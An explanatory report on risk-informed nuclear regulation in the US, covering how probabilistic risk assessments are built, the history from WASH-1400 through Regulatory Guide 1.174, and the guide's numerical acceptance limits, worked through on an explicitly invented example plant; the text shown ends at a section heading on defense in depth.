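# Risk-informed nuclear regulation: how probabilistic risk estimates earn regulatory credit, and whether AI risk estimates could

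## What does a nuclear regulator require, and what does a risk assessment calculate?

Under risk-informed regulation, officials who oversee hazardous facilities weigh estimates of how often accidents would happen alongside fixed engineering rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, has partly worked this way since the 1990s. An operator who wants a requirement relaxed can submit a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the ways an accident can happen and estimates how often each would occur and what it would cause. The NRC can grant the request if the estimated added risk is small and the change also passes a set of engineering tests. Whether AI risk estimates could carry similar weight depends on the requirements the nuclear estimates had to meet.

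The NRC has kept its fixed rules, which are older than the risk models. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets out the staff's method for weighing such requests and describes PRA as a complement to the agency's deterministic approach.

### Deterministic licensing

A deterministic rule requires a plant to withstand specified accidents under fixed assumptions, regardless of how likely those accidents are. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) contrasts this approach with risk-informed rules, which use probability and consequence to set priorities.

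For the reactors now running in the United States, much of the deterministic method rests on the General Design Criteria, an appendix to Part 50 of Title 10 of the federal code. J.N. Sorensen's *Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A & B* (NRC, 2002) counts 55 of them and dates their adoption to February 1971. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, designers must provide for some events that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as losing all the grid electricity that runs the plant's own pumps and controls. They must also provide for accidents that nobody expects, including a break in the reactor's cooling system of any size up to a clean severing of the largest pipe, with water escaping from both ends. For earthquakes, floods and storms, they must consider the most severe cases on record for the site and its surroundings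 and add margin, because the records are short and imprecise.

The analysis then makes further assumptions that are unfavorable to the plant. The plant must have one electrical supply on site, usually diesel generators, and another from the grid, and each must be able to keep the core cool without the other. The calculated result must stay within a limit at which engineers assume failure, and the distance between the two is the safety margin.

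The best known of these assumptions is the single-failure criterion. The designer assumes that any one component fails in addition to the accident itself, and the safety system must still do its job. If one occurrence disables several components, those losses count together as a single failure. By Sorensen's count, nine of the 55 criteria include this assumption. It forces redundancy, so a plant that needs one diesel generator installs two. The designer need not assume that the second diesel also fails independently, and the result is the same whether a diesel fails once in five starts or once in five hundred. Sorensen called the criteria qualitative for this reason. Their drafters required redundancy and diversity and assumed this would make systems reliable, without setting a numerical target. NRC staff later sketched risk-informed alternatives, but in 2005 the NRC's advisory committee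 agreed with the staff that it was premature to select one.

The list of events also determines how carefully an owner must look after each part of the plant. ("Component" here covers everything the regulations call "structures, systems and components".) eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions* defines a component as safety-related if the plant relies on it during and after a design basis event to keep the reactor's pressure boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people offsite to doses near the NRC's guideline values. Safety-related components carry extra obligations, known as special treatment. These include a formal quality-assurance program, environmental qualification of electrical equipment, periodic testing and inspection, earthquake qualification, and reports to the NRC about certain events. eCFR's *§ 50.69 Risk-informed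 categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* lists these obligations and lets owners drop many of them for components that matter little.

Much therefore depends on which events count as design basis events. In July 2026 the NRC proposed adding definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to § 50.2. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency called the selection of these events a "critical prerequisite", because they determine which components need stricter treatment, and said it wanted to focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

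The deterministic rules have long included judgments about likelihood, such as what counts as "credible". Under Criterion 4, a designer need not design for the whipping pipes and flying fragments from a pipe rupture if the NRC has approved an analysis showing that the rupture is extremely unlikely. The criterion does not give a numerical threshold for "extremely unlikely".

### Building a risk assessment

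A PRA estimates many of the quantities that a deterministic analysis assumes. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* lists three questions that analysts try to answer: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Modern assessments add a fourth, how confident the analysts are in the other answers. Deterministic analysts tend to make pessimistic assumptions, whereas the commission asked in its 1995 policy statement for PRAs to be as realistic as practicable.

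The steps are easiest to follow on an example. The plant below is invented, and so are all of its numbers.

Analysts first list the initiating events, which are disturbances to normal operation, and estimate how often each one occurs. A typical question, from an NRC fact sheet, is "How often do we expect a pipe of this size to break?" At the invented plant, the event is a loss of offsite power, which happens 0.03 times a year, or about once every 33 years.

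For each initiating event, the analysts then draw an event tree, a branching diagram of the ways the plant and its crew could respond. Each branch point usually stands for a system that has to work, and each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe recovery or a damaged core, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. At the invented plant, two diesel generators are designed to start when the grid fails, and either one is enough. If both fail, the last source of cooling is a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, and it fails one time in ten. The chance that both diesels fail is 0.0014, as explained below.

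| Diesel generators | Last line of cooling | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Core safe | 0.03 × 0.9986 ≈ 0.03 |
| Both fail | Works | Core safe | 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.9 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The bottom row amounts to one core-damaging accident of this type in about 240,000 years of operation. A real tree has many more branches. For example, other pumps and valves have to work even if a diesel is running, and the crew may restore grid power before the core overheats.

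The figure for the diesels comes from a fault tree, a second kind of diagram in which the analyst starts from the failure of a whole system and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. A diesel may fail to start, stop after starting, be out of service for maintenance, or have a fuel valve that someone left shut. The analyst joins alternative causes with an "or" and failures that must occur together with an "and", and can then find the smallest combinations that disable the system.

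Each item at the bottom of the tree needs a probability, and for equipment this comes mostly from records. If diesels of a certain type failed 20 times in 1,000 attempted starts, the estimate is 0.02 per start. Many components fail so seldom that one plant's records contain almost no failures, so analysts pool records across plants. For its Level 3 project, an assessment of a single site, the NRC published an appendix listing the probabilities of individual failures in the model, the generic data behind many of them, and factors for failures that affect several components together. Because the probabilities are estimates, they come with uncertainty distributions.

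A risk assessment also covers human error, and the NRC's training course *PRA Technology and Regulatory Perspectives* (2016) has a module on human reliability analysis. The analyst estimates how likely operators are to miss a step or take it too late, given the time they have and the quality of their procedures and training. Suppose the 0.1 probability that the invented plant's last line of cooling fails consists of 0.03 for a broken pump and 0.07 for a crew that does not start it in time. Drills that halved the crew's share would lower the 0.1 to 0.065 and the frequency of the whole sequence to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year, with no change to the equipment.

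Redundant machines raise a harder problem. Let q = 0.02 be the probability that a given diesel fails. If the two failed independently of each other, both would fail with probability q², which is 0.0004, and the core-damage sequence would come to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. But the diesels may have the same manufacturer, the same batch of fuel and the same maintenance crew, who can make the same mistake twice. A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant components for one such shared reason. The simplest way to model it is to say that a share β of each diesel's failures also takes out the other one. With β = 0.05:

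P(both fail) ≈ q² + βq = 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014

Sequence frequency ≈ 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

(The sum slightly overstates the probability, because q² still includes the shared failures. Taking them out gives 0.00136.)

Only one diesel failure in twenty has a shared cause, yet those failures make the sequence 3.5 times as frequent and account for about 70 percent of it. They also limit the benefit of adding more diesels. If a third identical diesel were added and the same shared causes disabled all three, the sequence frequency would fall only to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. An analyst who assumed independence would have reported 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, more than a hundred times less. Replacing one of the two diesels with a different make would lower the frequency further, to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, if it cut β to 0.01.

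This is the kind of failure that the deterministic rules handle least well. The introduction to the General Design Criteria still lists matters that the drafters had not settled, including the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in the systems that shut the reactor down. Section 50.2 calls the loss of both the grid and the on-site generators a station blackout, which the code treats separately from design-basis accidents. It is the only route to core damage in the table for the invented plant.

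The β method is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every machine in the group. The NRC's Level 3 project uses a finer method, alpha factors, in which analysts separately estimate what fraction of failure events involve one machine, two, three and so on. Both methods rely on thin data because shared failures are rare, and the analyst has to decide whether a failure that happened at another plant could happen at this one.

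### From core damage to health effects

Analysts divide a PRA into three levels, and each level takes its input from the one before. Level 1 ends at damage to the reactor core. The analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end there, over all initiating events, to get the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. The 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ from the invented plant would be one entry in that sum, and the operator could compare the total with the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴. Nobody can check such a total by waiting for accidents at one plant, so confidence in it has to come from the failure records and the completeness of the trees. Totals for different plants are comparable only if their scope matches, since one PRA may cover only full-power operation and another may include shutdown periods and earthquakes.

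In Level 2 the analysts follow the accident from the damaged core into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. They consider, for instance, whether steam generator tubes rupture and whether water can still cool the debris. They also estimate how much radioactivity would escape, of what kind and how soon. The usual measure in the United States is the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated yearly frequency of large releases before the authorities can protect people nearby. If one in ten of the invented plant's core-damage accidents led to such a release, this sequence would add 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the LERF.

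Countries define "large" and "early" differently. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, summarized a survey of more than twenty national organizations for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Canada's regulator counts a release as large if it exceeds 10¹⁴ becquerels of cesium-137 or would force people to relocate for a long time. The Czech operator counts releases of more than 1 percent of the cesium-137 within about ten hours of fuel damage. LERFs from different countries may therefore measure different things.

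In a Level 3 assessment, analysts use data on weather, population and evacuation to estimate early deaths, later cancers and contaminated land outside the plant. They need these estimates to compare a plant directly with the quantitative health objectives, the NRC's 1986 targets that limit a plant's added risk of death to 0.1 percent of other such risks. Gordon and colleagues found that most operating power reactors in the countries they surveyed have Level 1 and 2 assessments, but that Level 3 assessments are less common. For decisions about existing US plants, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 instead uses CDF as a substitute for the risk of dying of cancer later, and LERF for the risk of dying soon after the accident.

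### Two meanings of credit

Engineers take credit for a safety feature when they count it in an analysis as reducing risk. At the invented plant, they credit the steam-driven pump with working nine times in ten. If they gave it no credit, they would set its failure probability to 1, and the sequence would be ten times as frequent, at 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The NRC uses the word this way in § 50.69, which refers to functions "credited for mitigation and prevention of severe accidents".

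Credit of this kind has conditions, because a backup is worth little if it fails along with the thing it backs up. Under the definition in Section 50.2, for example, an alternate power source for station blackout must be available in time, have enough capacity and reliability, and have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the grid or the plant's own emergency generators.

Credit can also mean relief from a rule, when an operator uses the model to show that a requirement does little to reduce risk and the regulator relaxes it. Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to test the diesels less often, and the analysts expect this to raise q from 0.02 to 0.022. The probability that both fail rises from 0.0014 to 0.00158, and the frequency of the sequence rises by about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The NRC would add the effect on every other sequence that involves the diesels and compare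 the total increase with its acceptance limits. Similarly, § 50.69 lets the owner replace much of the special treatment of a safety-related component with lighter measures if the component has low safety significance.

The relief an operator can get depends on the credit already in the model. Without any credit for the steam-driven pump, the same change in diesel testing would add 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, ten times as much. With the pump in the model but common-cause failure left out, it would add only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the proper figure. A reviewer deciding how often the owner must test the diesels therefore also has to check the pump's failure probability of 0.1, although nobody has proposed changing anything about the pump.

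## How did risk estimates come to justify relaxing a rule?

Until the 1970s, American regulators put little trust in figures like the 0.1 for the invented plant's pump. In 1953, the director of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes and combining their probabilities. According to *WASH-1400*, Bartel's (2016) short history for the NRC, the company concluded eight months later that it could not get realistic numbers this way. Its statisticians did not know the reactors, its engineers did not know statistics, and its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure.

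The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until the NRC took over in January 1975, could estimate how bad an accident might be but had no good way to estimate how likely it was. In a 1957 study for Congress, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock and published by the American Nuclear Society, the AEC polled experts, put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, and conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

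### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC began a study to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, the law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it with Saul Levine of the AEC. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a blog history, some AEC officials hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. Others doubted that the method was ready, including Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, who questioned whether enough failure data existed. Bartel notes that NASA was moving away from fault trees because its own numbers were so uncertain.

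The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its document number, WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to trace thousands of accident paths. They then combined the possible releases with weather records and census data, 140,000 combinations in all, to estimate deaths and injuries. Their main results were:

| Outcome | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
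|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the largest number reported | about 1 in 1 billion |

According to the team's executive summary, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor killing that many in a US population center. A person living near a reactor had an estimated one chance in 5 billion each year of dying in an accident there.

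These comparisons counted only deaths within about a year because, the team explained, it had no data on the long-term effects of fires or air crashes. Leaving out long-term effects favored reactors. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance, a table later in the summary gives about 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. By the odds in the table above, the same accident would cause fewer than ten early deaths.

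The study still had practical value. It identified a previously unknown problem with check valves as the largest contributor to core melt in pressurized-water reactors, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. In a review now in the NRC archive, the AEC's regulatory staff called the 1974 draft a "significant breakthrough". They thought its accident probabilities were generally too pessimistic, but noted that it did not cover every kind of accident. When the study was published, the NRC endorsed it as an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk.

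### The Lewis review and the 1979 statement

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency about his misgivings, particularly over the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara. It included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had taken no part in the dispute.

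Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and urged the NRC to adopt it faster, but criticized how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They could not tell whether the team's core-melt figure was too high or too low. The team had handled common-cause failures poorly and might have missed some accidents, which would make the figure too low. It had also given operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and had used many of the regulators' pessimistic assumptions, which would make the figure too high. Lewis and colleagues were certain, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Charts in the summary of Rasmussen's report put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of five either way.

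Operating experience was too short to test the study's estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one in 100 per reactor-year, 200 times the study's estimate. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the true rate was well below the limit set by experience. The other members did not join him in this, and argued that the method was still useful for ranking accidents and that analysts could make credible estimates for the parts of a plant for which they had enough data or expertise.

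The group also criticized how the NRC had checked the study. It thought only systematic and deep peer review could give confidence in a study this large, but the report was so hard to follow that reviewers could not trace its calculations. The study's staff had sometimes evaded sound criticisms or failed to acknowledge them. The group called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report".

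Industry analysts defended the study's numbers. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But they also found its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so they agreed with Lewis that the study understated its uncertainty. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, went further in a letter in the NRC archive, calling the estimates "technically indefensible" and asking for a thorough rethinking of how the agency used risk assessment.

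In a policy statement on January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. In the same statement, it supported the extended use of risk assessment in regulatory decisions. Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), published nine days later, reflects only the criticism in its headline.

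The instructions sent to staff with the statement set early conditions for using risk estimates. Staff could use the techniques to rank accident sequences, and could compare alternative designs or requirements if they took the Lewis criticisms into account. They could not use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They also could not estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem without adequate data and either a measure of the uncertainty or a conservative analysis. The NRC also told them to review how much past licensing decisions had relied on the study.

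Four days later Commissioner Victor Gilinsky asked his colleagues for a brief public account of the NRC's basis for licensing reactors. He expected the account to rely heavily on the safety record (Gilinsky 1979, *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*). Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie used the safety record to make that case to a House subcommittee on February 26, citing about 440 reactor-years of licensed commercial operation (Hendrie 1979, *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*).

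### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure, as designed, but then failed to close, letting cooling water escape. The President's Commission on the accident found that a control-room light showed that the valve had received a signal, not whether it had moved. The operators had not been trained for what followed, and their mistakes turned "what should have been a minor incident" into an accident that damaged the core.

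The accident combined a disturbance in normal operation, a small leak and human error, all of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect that finding. Thomas Pigford, a member of the President's Commission, wrote in his separate opinion, *Supplemental View*, that analysts had studied and predicted an accident of this type, though he agreed that small breaks needed more attention. People who had dismissed risk assessment now had an example of a warning that the agency could have acted on.

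The accident gave much weaker support to the study's numbers. At the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt within the 440 reactor-years that Hendrie cited was about 2 percent. If the estimate was 12 times too high, as Science Applications argued, the chance was about 0.2 percent. A single accident cannot establish a rate, but this one gave more reason to think the estimate was too low than too high.

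It also led analysts to look more closely at events that had stopped short of disaster. In 1982 the NRC published a study of accident precursors, summarized in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The NRC study's analysts screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and found 52 that were significant for risk. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires added almost nothing to the overall risk, a conclusion the Lewis group had refused to accept.

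### A number for "safe enough"

Rasmussen's team had declined to say whether the risk was acceptable and left that judgment to a broader part of society. The NRC took up the question after Three Mile Island. In September 1980, one of its contractors was drafting a comparison of possible goals, *Comparative Review of Risk Assessment, Safety Goals and Related Concepts* (Sponsler, 1980). The commission published its own goals, the quantitative health objectives, on August 4, 1986. Under these objectives, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

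Two death rates turn that percentage into frequencies. If about 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer:

Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

Cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The first limit is one death a year per 2 million people, and the second is one per 500,000. These figures change slightly with the statistics used. The 1975 study's tables give one accidental death a year per 1,600 people and 17,000 cancers a year per 10 million, which would make the limits about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The study's estimate of the prompt risk, one in 5 billion, was about 1/2,500 of the objective, though the NRC had by then stopped relying on such totals.

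The objectives gave regulators a benchmark that did not depend on any one plant or model. But they cover only the risk of death to individuals. They leave out a release that forces thousands of people from their homes but kills nobody, although Lewis and colleagues had credited the 1975 study with showing that consequences such as contaminated land mattered.

Checking a plant against the NRC's safety goals takes a Level 3 assessment, so the commission also needed a target that analysts could check by modeling the plant alone. *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (NRC, 1998) traces that target, a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, to a memorandum the commissioners sent to the staff on June 15, 1990.

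The matching figure for large early releases came from NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five US plants that the NRC finished at about the same time. It updated and extended the 1975 work, and the calculated health risks were well below the objectives for all five plants. NRC staff took the plants closest to the limits and calculated how frequent large early releases would have to be for the risk of prompt death to just reach its objective. They then made an allowance for shutdown periods, and in some cases for external events such as earthquakes, which the study had not fully analyzed, and arrived at 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

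NUREG-1150 also received the kind of scrutiny that the Lewis group had found lacking in 1978. The NRC expected to rely on the report in its severe-accident policy, so in June 1989 it formed a committee of American and foreign reactor-safety experts to review the report's methods and conclusions.

Five plants could not represent a hundred, however, because designs and sites differ. In 1988 the NRC asked each operator to examine its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and operators generally did so by building a PRA. These individual plant examinations gave most sites their own risk model, but because they were meant to find weaknesses, they were not necessarily good enough to justify removing a requirement. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant risk studies assumed that aging did no damage, that reactor vessels could not fail, and that workers made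 far fewer mistakes than the operating record showed.

### From the 1995 policy to Regulatory Guide 1.174

On August 16, 1995, the commission adopted a policy statement calling for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the state of the art in methods and data allowed. It also said that regulators should use PRA to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in existing requirements. In 1979 the commission had accepted risk estimates mainly as a way to rank problems. Now it said they should also be used to remove requirements, though existing rules would stay in force until the agency changed them.

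The commission expected better safety decisions, more efficient use of its own staff and less unnecessary burden on operators. The policy also allowed PRA to support new requirements, but operators could choose which requirements to challenge, while the NRC had to justify additions under its backfit rule, which limits the changes it can impose on existing plants. In the guide that followed, the staff tried to correct for this by telling operators to look for places where requirements should be tightened as well as relaxed, "not just to eliminate requirements the licensee sees as undesirable".

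The NRC published that guide, Regulatory Guide 1.174, as a draft for comment in June 1997 and in final form in July 1998. It received about 40 sets of written comments. Its list of commenters includes the industry's trade association, reactor vendors and 18 utilities, but no citizens' or environmental group. The trade association praised the effort, but commenters called the 10⁻⁴ benchmark overly conservative, wanted plants above it to have room for small increases in risk, and complained about the cost of preparing applications. The staff kept the benchmark but added a category of very small risk increases that operators could generally make without a detailed assessment of the plant's total risk.

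The NRC could in theory have let operators drop every measure not needed for "adequate protection" of the public, the legal minimum that the agency must ensure regardless of cost. It allowed only small increases in estimated risk, and only where enough defense in depth and safety margin remained, explaining that the estimates were uncertain and that new safety problems were still emerging at plants. Operators who thought these limits too strict were asking the agency to rely on the risk totals more than it was willing to.

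### What was in place by 1998

The NRC had met the condition of a numerical goal most fully, since it had benchmarks for core damage and large early releases that it could trace to the 1986 objectives. The individual examinations had also produced plant models, though their quality varied.

Two more decades of operation and systematic work on event reports had improved the data, more for ordinary equipment than for shared failures and human error.

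The NRC gave its reviewers written guidance for the first time in a new chapter of its Standard Review Plan, issued with the guide, and the industry had begun peer reviews of PRAs by outside experts. However, in 1998 the NRC had neither written a formal standard to check PRAs against nor endorsed one from industry. The staff had drafted a description of a good PRA in 1997, but commenters called it excessive for many applications, and the final guide no longer referred to it. The NRC expected a standard later. Until then, its staff would judge each operator's model case by case, according to how much the decision depended on it.

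## How does Regulatory Guide 1.174 decide whether a rise in risk is acceptable?

An owner who wants to relax a requirement usually has to ask the NRC to amend the plant's license or grant an exemption. Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes one way to support that request with a risk assessment. Owners may use another method if it gives the NRC staff enough grounds for a decision. The guide covers only light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. Revision 3, which appears to be the current version, replaced a 2011 revision in January 2018, mainly because the commissioners had asked for more precise language on defense in depth.

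Further changes may be coming. According to Power Magazine, a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which went out for comment in August, proposes supplementing the existing guidance with instructions for reviewing PRAs and other risk evaluations.

### Five principles and four steps

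The NRC staff expect a change to satisfy five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption from one of them.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth, the practice of protecting the public with several successive layers.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's 1986 safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change afterwards.

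A low risk estimate cannot make up for failing one of the other principles. Suppose an owner's model put the core damage frequency (CDF) at 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Large early releases cannot be more frequent than core damage, so removing the containment building would raise their frequency (LERF) by less than 10⁻⁷, which the guide counts as very small. The change would still fail the defense-in-depth principle because it removes a whole layer of protection. The staff insist on defense in depth because both the PRA and the traditional analysis leave out unknown or unforeseen failures.

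The process has four steps, which the owner may repeat. The owner first defines the change, identifying the affected parts of the licensing basis (the requirements and commitments the plant must meet to keep its license) and the original reason for each requirement. The owner then does traditional and probabilistic engineering analyses, plans how to introduce and monitor the change, and submits the request.

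Submitting risk information is voluntary at this stage. If a request goes beyond positions the staff have already approved, they may ask for a risk assessment. If the owner declines, the staff review the request on traditional engineering grounds alone. However, if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, the staff ask for risk information and will not approve the change until they have reasonable assurance that the public will be adequately protected.

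Like the 1998 version, Revision 3 holds plants to more than adequate protection, the legal minimum, because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging. The staff want plants to run routinely at a "prudent margin" above that minimum. Suppose engineers found a flaw that raised a plant's CDF from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. It would still be below the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴, and the owner could fix the flaw without an emergency. If the NRC had let the plant run at the legal minimum, the same flaw would have left the public without adequate protection.

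### The numerical limits

To apply the principle on small increases, the staff compare the change in risk with the plant's total risk. They do this for both CDF and LERF, and a request has to pass both tests.

| Change in CDF per reactor-year | Change in LERF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Clear decrease | Clear decrease | The change satisfies the principle, and the owner need not calculate the total |
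| Increase below 10⁻⁶ | Increase below 10⁻⁷ | The NRC considers it whatever the total |
| Increase of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Increase of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Increase above 10⁻⁵ | Increase above 10⁻⁶ | The NRC does not normally consider it |

Total CDF can still matter when the increase is very small. If there are signs that a plant's CDF is well above 10⁻⁴, the staff want the owner to look for ways to reduce it, and the owner may have to explain why no reduction is needed before the NRC will consider even a very small increase. Such signs include a high result from a partial risk study, a weakness found in a study of safety margins, or worrying experience at the plant.

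The invented plant from the first section shows how this works. Suppose its total CDF is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the owner wants to test the two emergency diesel generators less often. A diesel on standby can develop a fault that nobody notices until the next test, so longer intervals raise q, the probability that a diesel fails when needed. The analysts expect q to rise from 0.02 to 0.03. With the same 5 percent share of common-cause failures:

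P(both fail) ≈ 0.03² + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0024

Sequence frequency ≈ 0.03 × 0.0024 × 0.1 = 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

Increase ≈ 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ − 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year

If the diesels matter in no other accident sequence, the plant's CDF rises to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The increase is in the middle range, so the owner has to show that the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴, which it is. The smaller change in the first section, which raised q only to 0.022, added 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the owner would not have had to calculate the total.

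The request could still fail the LERF test. If one in ten core-damage accidents leads to a large early release, LERF rises by 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, to about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the request passes. If half of the blackout accidents led to one, the same change in testing would add 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to LERF, a larger increase than the NRC normally considers.

### How the limits relate to the health objectives

The CDF benchmark stands in for the health objective on fatal cancer, about 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and the LERF benchmark for the one on prompt death, about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing each objective by its benchmark shows what this assumes about the consequences of an accident:

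Cancer: 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.02

Early death: 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 0.05

A plant exactly at the CDF benchmark meets the cancer objective if core damage gives an average nearby resident at most a 2 percent chance of dying of cancer as a result. A plant exactly at the LERF benchmark meets the early-death objective if a large early release gives that resident at most a 5 percent chance of dying soon afterwards. Because the NRC based the LERF benchmark on the plants closest to the limits, plants with milder accident consequences should fall further below those limits. A plant where each accident released much more radioactivity, or where evacuation took much longer, could meet both benchmarks and still miss an objective.

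LERF is a proxy for the risk of early deaths, so it includes only releases that could cause early health effects. Such a release could happen if the containment failed soon after the molten core breached the reactor vessel, or if radioactivity bypassed the containment. Owners may propose to use the health objectives directly, but the staff would then also have to examine the assumptions of a Level 3 assessment.

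During some shutdown work the containment is open, and a separate limit on early releases is impractical. The staff then let owners use a stricter benchmark for total CDF, such as 10⁻⁵. This matches the LERF benchmark, which makes sense if any core damage could lead straight to a release.

The NRC normally considers increases in risk only if they are at most a tenth of the same benchmarks. It classes an increase of less than a hundredth of a benchmark as very small.

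### Why the boundaries are blurred

The NRC shaded the charts in the guide to blur the boundaries between the ranges, and the staff describe the limits as "indicative". This is partly because the agency wants discretion and partly because the calculated figures are not precise enough to place a request firmly on one side of a line. For example, modelers treat all pipe breaks within a size range as if they had the same bounding size, and they assume that a pump that fails while running failed at the moment it was needed. Such simplifications can bias the result in either direction. The review becomes more intensive as the figures approach a boundary.

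An owner whose estimated risk increase is slightly above a limit can therefore still argue for approval, for instance because the analysts made pessimistic assumptions or left out a benefit they could not quantify. The staff warn owners to look equally hard for unquantified harms, such as extra work for the crew. A request near or slightly above a limit should also cover the cumulative effect of earlier changes, whether a version that adds less risk is practical, and what benefit justifies the increase.

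If the limit were sharp, so that 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ passed and 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ failed, an owner would have a strong incentive to adjust a debatable assumption to get below it. Blurred limits reduce that incentive but make decisions harder to predict. The staff concede that comparing results with the limits is "somewhat subjective" and want the reasons for each decision documented.

The flexibility applies only when the NRC reviews the request. Some programs let owners approve certain changes themselves, but only if the figure is within the limit. If it is above the limit, the owner can submit the change to the NRC with more information.

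### Seven tests of defense in depth

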